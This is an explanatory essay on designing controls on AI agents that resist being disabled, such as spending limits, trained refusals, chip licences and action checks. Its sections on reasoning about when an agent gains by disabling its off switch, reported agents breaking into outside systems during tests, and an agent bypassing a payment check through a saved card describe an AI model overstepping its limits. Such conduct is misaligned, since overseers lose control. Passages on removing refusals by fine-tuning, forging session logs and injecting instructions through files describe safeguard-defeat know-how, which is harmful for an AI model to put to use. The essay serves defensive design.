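# Making Mandatory Controls on AI Systems Hard to Disable

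## What makes a control hard to disable

A mandatory control on an AI system is a restriction that must keep working even when it gets in the way of the company running the system, that company's customers, or the task the AI is carrying out. It may be a refusal trained into a language model, a check on outgoing payments, or a processor that stops without a valid permission. In each case, the enforcement layer is the hardware or software that permits, blocks or stops the system's actions according to a stated rule. Much of the theory behind such controls comes from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and could not assume that all of them were honest.

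A company might use an AI agent to buy supplies. An agent here means a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an ordering system and a payment account, so that its output triggers actions in the world. The company's agent compares offers, places orders and pays for them, and it may spend at most 5,000 euros a day. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is whoever runs the AI system, which is the company in this example but is sometimes the developer. The user is the person or customer who gives the system work, such as a workshop foreman who needs a new pump.

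Some existing products prevent an AI agent from removing a limit like the 5,000-euro one. The financial company Mercury offers a payment card for AI agents, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a human has to create the card and the agent cannot bypass or raise its own limit. The human who created the card can presumably change the limit whenever the company likes, and most companies would want that. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls a control discretionary when the creator of the protected object may change it. A mandatory control is one the creator may not change. If a law prescribes the 5,000-euro limit, or an insurer refuses to cover the company's agent without it, the finance director may not lift the limit because it was not her choice to impose it.

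### Who has a reason to remove it

The operator is in the strongest position to disable a control because it holds the administrator passwords, chooses the software and may own the computer everything runs on. Its reason can be ordinary, such as a supplier's discount on a 9,000-euro order that expires at midnight.

The user, in this case the foreman who wants his pump, has much less access. He can type requests, attach documents and perhaps approve a purchase, but he doesn't have an administrator's password.

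An outside attacker, who wants to make money or do damage, starts with no account. But an agent that reads offers and invoices will also read whatever an attacker has written into them, so outsiders can influence the system without breaking in.

The AI itself could also disable the control, using the tools and credentials that the company gave it. Even without ill will, a model told to get a pump today may bypass the limit because it prevents the model from finishing the task. The model may have an incentive to keep itself running for the same reason. The developer could also disable the control by changing the model in an update, and complaints from paying customers are a reason to do so.

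The most important distinction among these parties is between intruders, who must first get in, and "malicious users", who already have legitimate access. Anderson (1972) drew it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that advised the Air Force. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) judged the defences against intruders largely adequate but found no adequate defence against malicious users on most systems. The Air Force owned its computers and wanted its controls to hold. A mandatory control on an AI system is in an even worse position, because the company with the purchasing agent also owns its computers but may want the control removed.

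### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson proposed the reference monitor as a defense against malicious users. Every relevant action must pass its check, those it governs must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and tests are complete.

A control is **always invoked** when no relevant action can reach its target without passing the check, a property security engineers also call complete mediation. For the purchasing agent, a relevant action is anything that commits the company's money. A check built into the card-payment tool covers card payments, but not goods that a supplier delivers now and bills at the end of the month, or a subscription that renews itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's requirements to current AI agents and makes the general point that a check outside the model constrains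 only the path it covers.

Anderson's own example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with that confinement suspended, even while working for the users the hardware was supposed to confine. Anderson concluded from the requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must be tamper-proof and verifiable too. If the finance department has a bulk-payment script that skips the limit, that script must meet the same standards as the limit itself.

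The timing of the check also matters. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a specification by staff of a security company, places the check at the last point where the system can still deny an action. The check should examine the final order, including its amount and recipient, because an order can change after someone has approved an earlier version. A daily limit is harder to enforce, because two orders of 3,000 euros that arrive at the same instant may each be checked before the other is counted. Wu and colleagues tested a related case, in which 32 simultaneous attempts tried to use one single-use permission for a financial transfer. Exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials, so the bookkeeping is feasible, at least in a small test program. They state that their scheme does not establish complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the check. That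 depends on whether the company has left other routes to the money open.

**Tamper-proof.** Anderson counted changes made by hand as tampering, as well as changes made by a program. For the spending limit, this means protecting the number 5,000, the running total, and the clock that determines when a new day begins. The clock is easy to forget. Li and colleagues list the lack of a trusted clock among the problems for which no ready-made operating-system defence carries over to agents, because an agent may learn the time as text from one of its tools.

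How hard a spending limit is to disable depends on where it is stored. A company could write "never spend more than 5,000 euros a day" into the agent's instructions. The model then receives that sentence together with the suppliers' invoices, and text in an invoice can override it. Li and colleagues find that rules of this sort fail all three of Anderson's requirements. If the limit is in a separate program on the company's server, the agent cannot change it, but the system administrator can. If the bank runs the program, the company's administrator cannot change it either. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) note on AI agents in payments lists the separation of decision-making from execution among the emerging safeguards. The company can still set a stricter limit of its own under such a separation. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, an operator's policy may add conditions to a root policy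 but may not weaken it, so the company could hold its agent to 3,000 euros a day but could not allow it 8,000.

The spending limit is easy to verify because its rule fits in one line: allow an order if today's spending plus the new amount is no more than 5,000 euros. A reviewer can read the code that enforces it in an afternoon. By contrast, GCOS III and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered too many to meet the verifiability requirement.

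The check becomes harder to verify as its rule becomes more sophisticated. "Buy only what the workshop really needs" calls for judgement, and if a second language model supplies it, nobody can establish in advance what that model will decide. Even the one-line rule depends on an operating system and a database written by others. Anderson worried about "trap doors", hidden entrances that a manufacturer's maintenance work could introduce, and wanted assurance about the compilers too. The requirements are also in tension with each other, because every extra payment route the check has to cover adds code for the reviewer to read.

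Trying to break the check is no substitute for verifying it. By 1972 every known "tiger team", a group that attacks a system to test it, had succeeded. But Anderson argued that if one failed, the security of the system would still be unknown. Similarly, if nobody gets an excessive order past the purchasing check for a month, that proves little about whether someone could.

### Hard to disable for whom?

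Most real devices are better described as tamper-resistant or tamper-evident than as tamper-proof. A control is tamper-resistant when it is hard to alter without authorisation, and tamper-evident when an alteration leaves a detectable trace. A wax seal, for example, shows that a letter has been opened but does little to prevent it. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a similar safeguard in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records price limits and approvals in cryptographically signed "mandates". Changing a mandate's text would invalidate its signature, so an altered limit would be detectable, but detection alone would not stop the payment.

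Defeating a control means making it ineffective without authorisation, whereas an override is an authorised, designed way of suspending it. The two can look identical in the accounts. Suppose the insurance contract lets the finance director and the insurer's duty desk jointly release 9,000 euros in an emergency, and they do so to buy a pump. They have used an override. An administrator who quietly sets the stored limit to 9,000 for the afternoon has defeated the control, even if the money is spent on the same pump.

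As for the claim that a control "cannot be bypassed", it has no definite meaning until someone adds by whom, with what budget and starting from what access. Anderson made the definition of the threat the first step in building a secure system. A more recent scale puts numbers on it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use five classes of adversary that an earlier RAND report on the theft of model weights had defined:

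- one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000;
- one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000;
- ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access;
- a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state;
- a thousand specialists with years to spend, up to $1 billion and state infrastructure built over decades.

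Such a scale makes it possible to examine a claim about the spending limit, such as that a single professional with no account at the company, $10,000 and a few weeks cannot raise it. That claim may well be true of this outsider but false of the bank's own database administrator. However, the scale fits the purchasing agent imperfectly. RAND designed it for organisations that want to keep their secrets, so it covers thieves and disloyal employees but not an operator that, as a company, wants its own control removed. Such an operator does not need to break in and can take as long as it likes.

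### Four places to put the control

| Place | The spending limit in that place | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | The developer trains the model to decline purchases beyond a stated budget | The developer, by retraining; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy and the skill to retrain it |
| The provider's service | The company that hosts the model screens requests and outputs on its own servers | The provider; an operator can also leave for another provider or run a model itself |
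| The path between agent and tools | A separate program adds up the euros and refuses orders above the limit | Whoever administers the program: the operator if it runs in-house, the bank if it runs at the bank |
| The chip | The processor stops or slows without a valid permission | Whoever issues the permissions or controls the chip's built-in software; possibly an owner with the chip in hand and enough skill and equipment |

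The rows depend on one another. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't go through a provider's service. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that the use of locally run models is harder to monitor than the use of models available only through a provider's interface.

The places also differ in what a control there can distinguish. A program on the path to the bank can read the amount and recipient of each payment. A chip licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a processor stops or slows. It could halt the purchasing agent altogether but could not tell a 4,000-euro order from one of 6,000, because the chip carries out calculations without identifying the orders they relate to. That makes the chip better suited to a shutdown capability, the working technical means to stop a model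 or cut off access to it. Wherever the control sits, the insurer also needs to know that it is still there. Remote attestation addresses this by providing a signed statement from the hardware, checkable at a distance, of which software it is running.

### Where the design goals collide

Designers of a mandatory control want it to cover every path to the action it governs and to resist the adversaries they have named. They want any alteration to be detectable, any failure of the control to block the action, and the design to be simple enough to check. They also want the control to be acceptable to the people who use it, and most problems start with this requirement.

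Suppose the purchasing check has a fault and counts a Swedish supplier's kronor as euros, so that it stops the agent after purchases worth less than 500 euros. If the company can repair the program, it can also remove the limit, but if only the vendor can, the workshop has to wait for the vendor. Accepting only updates signed by the vendor protects the check better against the company, but lets whoever holds the signing key remove the limit. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, reprinted for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), extend complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an engineer most wants the check turned off. Factory workers, similarly, sometimes defeat interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating unless a safety condition holds, to get on with the job.

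A control is fail-closed if it blocks the action when the control is broken, missing or unreachable. The same principles give a good argument for this design. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists what to forbid lets things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The drawback is reduced availability. If the connection to the bank's check fails, nobody can buy the pump, and an attacker who could never raise the limit may still be able to stop all purchasing by cutting the connection. Frequent outages also give an honest operator a reason to defeat the control. The insurer might agree to allow 200 euros of purchases a day while the connection is down, which caps the loss but also lets everyone know exactly how much they could gain by cutting the connection.

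Keeping a control's design secret makes it harder to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the design public and only the keys secret, so that many reviewers could examine the mechanism and sceptical users could satisfy themselves that it was adequate. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed design secret. In a footnote that Levchenko also reproduces, they noted that some people disagreed, especially those used to military security, and argued that a secret design can make an attack less worthwhile, above all by raising the risk of detection. This argument matters little for the plain spending limit, since anyone learns the rule the first time it blocks an order. It matters more for a check that looks for suspicious patterns in the orders, because publishing the patterns tells a thief what to avoid. An insurer or regulator could inspect such a check in confidence, but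 the company whose orders it blocks would then have to trust the inspector's account of how it works.

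## Safeguards trained into a model's weights

The weights are the only one of the four places for a control that is copied along with the model. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer uses to predict the next word of a text. The developer first sets these numbers in pretraining, by training the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. The developer then uses a smaller round of training to teach the model to refuse certain requests. It shows the model examples of declined requests, or has people rate the model's answers, and adjusts the numbers until a refusal becomes the likely response to, say, a question about building a bomb. A company that downloads the finished model also receives this safeguard, which works without a connection to any server.

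A model's refusals and abilities are stored in the same numbers, its weights, so the developer has no separate refusal component to lock. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and adjust them away from refusing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the refusals, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

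One explanation is that refusal training barely changes what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. An operator can even lose the safeguard by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists harmless fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe before. A company that trains its purchasing agent on ten years of old orders could therefore weaken the agent's refusals.

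### Who holds the weights

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's machines, and customers only send and receive text. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and close accounts. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues point out that customers can remove refusals this way too, though the provider at least receives the training data and can end the arrangement.

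Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can decide which safeguards run alongside it. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially turn them off. The weights are therefore almost the only place where a developer's control could remain in place after release.

### Training against simulated tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. They applied their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, mainly to keep it from giving out knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks.

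TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It then repeats a loop, 750 times in these experiments:

1. A simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to bring the hazardous knowledge back.
2. The training program measures how badly the safeguard fails in the tampered copy.
3. The program adjusts the original model so that the same kind of attack would achieve less, while holding its processing of harmless text close to what it was before.

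The adjustment minimises a weighted sum, which in the biosecurity version was

4 × (failure of the safeguard after the simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to other abilities).

The results depended heavily on the definition of failure. Tamirisa and colleagues did better when they trained for uncertainty, so that the tampered copy would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words in a hazardous text, than when they made the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. Maximizing the error produced models that disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

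The tests of TAR used multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons knowledge but not itself dangerous. Guessing would score 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method. TAR also lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

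### Testing the claims again

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the inventors' tests on the published TAR model and on a second defence, RepNoise. The results of fine-tuning vary by chance, so they ran each of three attacks on TAR five times. The inventors' figures fell within the range of results, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise had reportedly kept a model refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the worst repeat runs at two of the three settings, the defended model was about as harmful as the original model without the defence.

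TAR also left in place the knowledge it was meant to remove. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than chance on the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues slightly changed the format of the questions. With both defences, further training on harmless material restored much of the lost performance, which couldn't have happened if the information were gone.

TAR's inventors summarized their results in a way that hid part of the problem. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, the headline figure was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variants of one approach, and only two were attacks that the inventors themselves had seen break the safeguard. An attacker needs just one attack that works, so the worst result is more useful to a regulator than the average. That version also claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. A later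 version claims hundreds, and thanks several of the critics for useful discussions.

Qi and colleagues conclude that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare them to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a claim about a model should be just as specific about the tools and the effort. They also ask evaluators to repeat their tests and to design attacks against the particular defence. This is demanding, but there is little other evidence to go on, because nobody can read billions of parameters and confirm that the model will keep refusing. Anderson's point about failed tiger-team attacks therefore applies fully to the weights.

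### Leaving the knowledge out

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested a different approach: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who later holds the weights has nothing to uncover. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the text they had collected and others on a version without material related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents were not flagged and were kept without further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. Running this model took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main one. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the review and dropped every flagged document,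 about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the filtered subject. This was more than ten times what the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in tests of unrelated abilities, a clear advantage over TAR.

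How much protection 10,000 steps provide depends on whether an attacker is short of computing power or training text. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, which cost roughly $200 according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", because anyone who can run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be the training text. Good material on a hazardous subject might require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work, although they concede that nobody understands this relationship well. On RAND's scale of adversaries, even the weakest class could afford $200, but tens of thousands of dollars would be too much for a single capable professional. Filtering may therefore stop that professional, unless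 someone else has already assembled the text and shared it.

Filtering also has limits unrelated to fine-tuning. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it would if the model could search the web. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it, so the model may not add much. Another difficulty is that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Casper and colleagues point out that in computer security, for example, the skills for attack and defence are closely intertwined. They also report that one attempt at filtering made no difference in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and that developers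 often publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

For mandatory controls in general, the most serious limit of filtering is that it seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not reliably harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency such as compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. The 5,000-euro limit also concerns behaviour, since removing documents could not leave a model able to place an order for 4,000 euros but unable to place one for 6,000.

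### What tests from 2026 found

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most damage to the safeguard. They counted only results where the model lost at most a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a compliant but incompetent model is of little use to a criminal. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

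Tampering could raise the scores of all 21 models above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly even before tampering, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

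Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The results were better against a deliberately weakened attack. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help an operator that damages a safeguard by accident, but it would not stop one that wants to remove it. The study covered only defences that rely on refusals, so its results neither strengthen nor weaken O'Brien and colleagues' case for data filtering.

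The standard for such tests is still changing. *TamperTest* tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier evaluations measured it only at the start and the end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because someone who runs the model may be able to get around its safeguards more easily without changing the weights. Even removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will resist tampering, according to the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

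Given these results, a developer deciding whether to publish a model would want to know what it can do once the safeguard is removed. Few developers seem to have tested this, or at least few have reported doing so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively evaluating this risk. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

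### No recall, and the case for publishing anyway

A provider can repair or withdraw a hosted model whose safeguards fail. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no access to the copies on other people's machines, and the holders of those copies don't have to install a better-protected version.

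The safeguard in a published model therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of when the developer released it. Other people can also modify the model and pass it on, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A licence can forbid this, but it doesn't remove existing copies, and the developer could not comply with a law that requires a shutdown capability because it no longer has one. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, first to a small group and then more widely, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while it still controls the weights. The developer then knows more when it decides whether to publish the weights, but it still can't reverse their publication.

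A good objection is that the ability to recall a model gives its provider power over everyone who relies on it. If the workshop's purchasing agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can change what the agent refuses, raise the price or retire the model. A company with its own copy can keep running the same agent whatever the developer decides. Casper and colleagues count this decentralisation of power among the main benefits of open weights, along with wider research.

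Publishing weights helps outside researchers test safeguards. Qi and colleagues could show that TAR's safeguard was weaker than claimed because its inventors had published the weights, and Hossain and colleagues also relied on published weights. A company with a hosted model could allow some of the same scrutiny by letting researchers examine its weights in private, but it would choose the researchers and could end their access after an embarrassing result. The case for publishing is strongest for models that would do little harm even without safeguards. It is much weaker for a model that is acceptable only because it refuses certain requests, since the tests so far suggest that a determined person with the weights can make it comply.

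## Checks placed between an AI system and its actions

A model that no longer refuses requests still can't spend a company's money just by producing text. Another program has to turn the text into an order or a bank transfer, and the company, its bank or its insurer can put a check there. The check may have to withstand attempts by the agent itself to get around it, since an agent can have a reason to do so without being given anything like a survival instinct.

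Researchers have long disagreed about whether an AI would resist being shut down. Some argued that it has no reason to unless someone programs it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro replied in 2008 that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell made the same point with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned the dispute into a small mathematical model.

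### When an agent gains from keeping its off switch

The game has two players, a human and a robot, which can stand for any AI agent. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much it is worth to the human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human.

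Suppose the purchasing agent has found a second-hand pump. It thinks the purchase has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 30% chance of being worth −10, because the pump may not fit. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- waiting for a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The agent does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the purchase is probably a good one, because the human will stop the bad purchases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the decision gives the agent information it lacks.

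Now suppose the human stops one good purchase in ten and lets one bad purchase in ten through. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × (−10) = 6, which is still more than the 4 from acting. But an agent that is certain of the +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by waiting. It believes the human can only make things worse, so it prefers the switch disabled.

With these stakes, waiting for the human is better for the agent than acting exactly when the human's error rate is lower than the agent's own estimate of the chance that the purchase is bad. If the human errs 10% of the time, the agent therefore has no incentive to wait once it is more than 90% confident that the purchase is good. This is true even when the agent's confidence is mistaken, which is when an off switch is most needed.

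Overruling a human is sometimes the correct choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the case in which the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

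Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, which depends on the action's true value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution as unrealistic, and found that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

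A developer might therefore try to build agents that are very unsure of themselves, but this would make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Additional uncertainty strengthens its incentive to keep the switch but reduces its usefulness, and the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from. An agent comparing hundreds of offers for pumps would therefore lose more than one comparing a few.

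The model also assumes that the agent wants what is best for the human and that the human's decision is its only source of information. If the agent could also learn from the pump's manual, for instance, it might gain by disabling the switch, reading the manual and deciding for itself. Nobody knows how to guarantee through training that an agent has the right goal and the right amount of doubt. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had exceeded the limits of security tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. Designers therefore want a check that works even when the agent would gain by defeating it.

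### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier 4,200 euros for a new pump. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source program that checks an agent's actions before they happen. With a few additions for the spending limit, a payment would pass through such a check as follows:

1. **Proposed action.** The model produces a structured request that names a tool and the details: the amount, the recipient's account and the invoice number. So far this is only text.
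2. **Interception.** A small piece of software inside the agent catches the request before any tool runs. It sends the details to a separate server and suspends the agent until an answer comes back.
3. **Rule evaluation.** The server extracts all the text in the request, including text buried several layers deep, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It then applies the operator's own rules. For the pump, it would add 4,200 euros to the day's total and look for the recipient on the list of approved suppliers.
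4. **Decision.** The server allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person. The agent stays paused while the person decides, for up to five minutes.
5. **Execution.** If the answer is yes, the payment order goes to the bank.
6. **Log.** The server signs a record of the request and the decision. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to any record breaks the chain.

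Someone could still swap the recipient's account number after a payment is approved but before it is made. Wu and colleagues deal with this by tying each approval to one exact action, so an approval to pay 4,200 euros to one account can't be used for any other payment. Their scheme also refuses an action when the evidence for it is missing, expired or contradictory. If the goods-received note for the pump contradicts the invoice, the check refuses the payment without having to work out which document is right.

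Such a check is fast enough for practical use. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each request, whereas a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to produce one. Yuan and colleagues also report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless requests. The figure for attacks is much less informative than the one for speed, because the team assembled the attacks themselves from known techniques and acknowledge that their detection patterns may miss new ones.

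### Who holds the key to the bank account

The most important design decision is whether the agent or only the check has the credential, the password or digital key that the bank requires before it moves money. If the agent has it, the agent can send a payment order straight to the bank, so the check works only as long as the agent chooses to use it. If only the check has it, the bank rejects any order the agent sends directly, so the agent can only propose payments to the check.

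This arrangement fails if the agent has a second way to spend money. Suppose the agent can also operate a web browser, and the foreman once saved the company's card in an online shop. The agent can buy a 9,000-euro pump there. The check still examines every bank transfer, and its log shows no violation, but it no longer provides complete mediation. It can't check the transfers properly either, because the running total leaves out the 9,000 euros. Yuan and colleagues say that AEGIS doesn't defend against calls made outside the software it monitors.

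Li and colleagues found ways around the file restrictions in three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. The restrictions applied to individual tools, so one tool could make a change that another had blocked. The agents can also start helper agents, which inherit their permissions. Payments are easier to control because a company can list its bank accounts and cards and check every payment from them, whereas a general-purpose computer offers far more ways to change a file.

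Like the credential, any log that a check relies on should be kept out of the agent's reach. The three coding agents keep their logs in files that their own tools can modify. When Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into a saved session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. A payment check that used such a log to confirm that the finance director had approved an order could accept a forged approval.

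The clock needs similar protection. Li and colleagues gave the agents a false time through a tool, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A false date written in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock instead. In the coding agents, an operator may also receive confirmation of a stop while the program keeps running, because the number that identifies a task belongs to a wrapper around the program.

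### Turning company policy into enforceable rules

Enforcing a spending limit requires only a running total, but many company rules depend on how a request came about. A company might forbid payments based on an unverified invoice, or require a manager's approval before an agent opens a customer's file. For rules like these, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a program that takes an existing agent and a set of formal rules and produces a version of the agent whose actions must pass a check against those rules.

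The check keeps a graph of everything that has happened. Each message, tool request and result is a point, with arrows leading to it from whatever influenced it. If several agents are working at once and one reads an invoice shortly before another makes a payment, the graph shows whether a chain of arrows connects the two events. An ordinary log lists events chronologically, so it may show that the invoice was read first, but not whether it influenced the payment.

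Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in a language based on Datalog, in which each rule has the form "this holds if all of these hold". Two rules are enough to define influence:

- event B depends on event A if an arrow runs from A to B;
- event C depends on event A if C depends on some event B and an arrow runs from A to B.

The definition of "depends" refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length. The company can then add a rule that denies any payment that depends on an unverified invoice, however many messages and helper agents lie in between. The check allows an action only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it, so anything the rules do not mention is blocked. The language also guarantees that the evaluation finishes, in a time that grows only moderately with the number of events. Without that guarantee, a badly written rule could halt all purchasing.

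When the check blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and may include a permitted alternative. How well the agent uses this information still depends on the model.

In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, access to classified files and email. One file contained planted instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written instruction against disclosure, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the check in place, it never sent them in five trials under each of three sets of rules. It also completed a harmless task, emailing a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague, in every trial.

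The main test used six tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations with an airline and a shop. Three language models attempted each task five times with the company's policy as written instructions, and five times with no written policy while the check enforced the rules. The table shows how many of its 30 attempts in each condition each model completed correctly.

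| Model | Written policy only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 30 |
| All three, out of 90 | 43 (48%) | 84 (93%) |

The largest improvement was in conversations where customers wanted to cancel a flight for a reason the airline does not accept, and either reworded the reason or kept insisting. The models handled 2 of 30 such conversations correctly with the written policy, and all 30 with enforcement. The enforced version took about 20% longer on average but cost about 3% less, because the model no longer had to read about 2,000 words of policy.

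The rise from 48% to 93% is in the share of tasks completed correctly, although Palumbo and colleagues describe it as an improvement in compliance. No run with enforcement broke a rule, so compliance in the narrow sense was 100%. The six failures with enforcement were other mistakes by GPT-5.2, such as leaving a passenger out of a booking. On the booking task, GPT-5.2 did worse with enforcement, succeeding in two of five attempts compared with four of five without it. Five attempts are too few to tell whether the check contributed to the difference.

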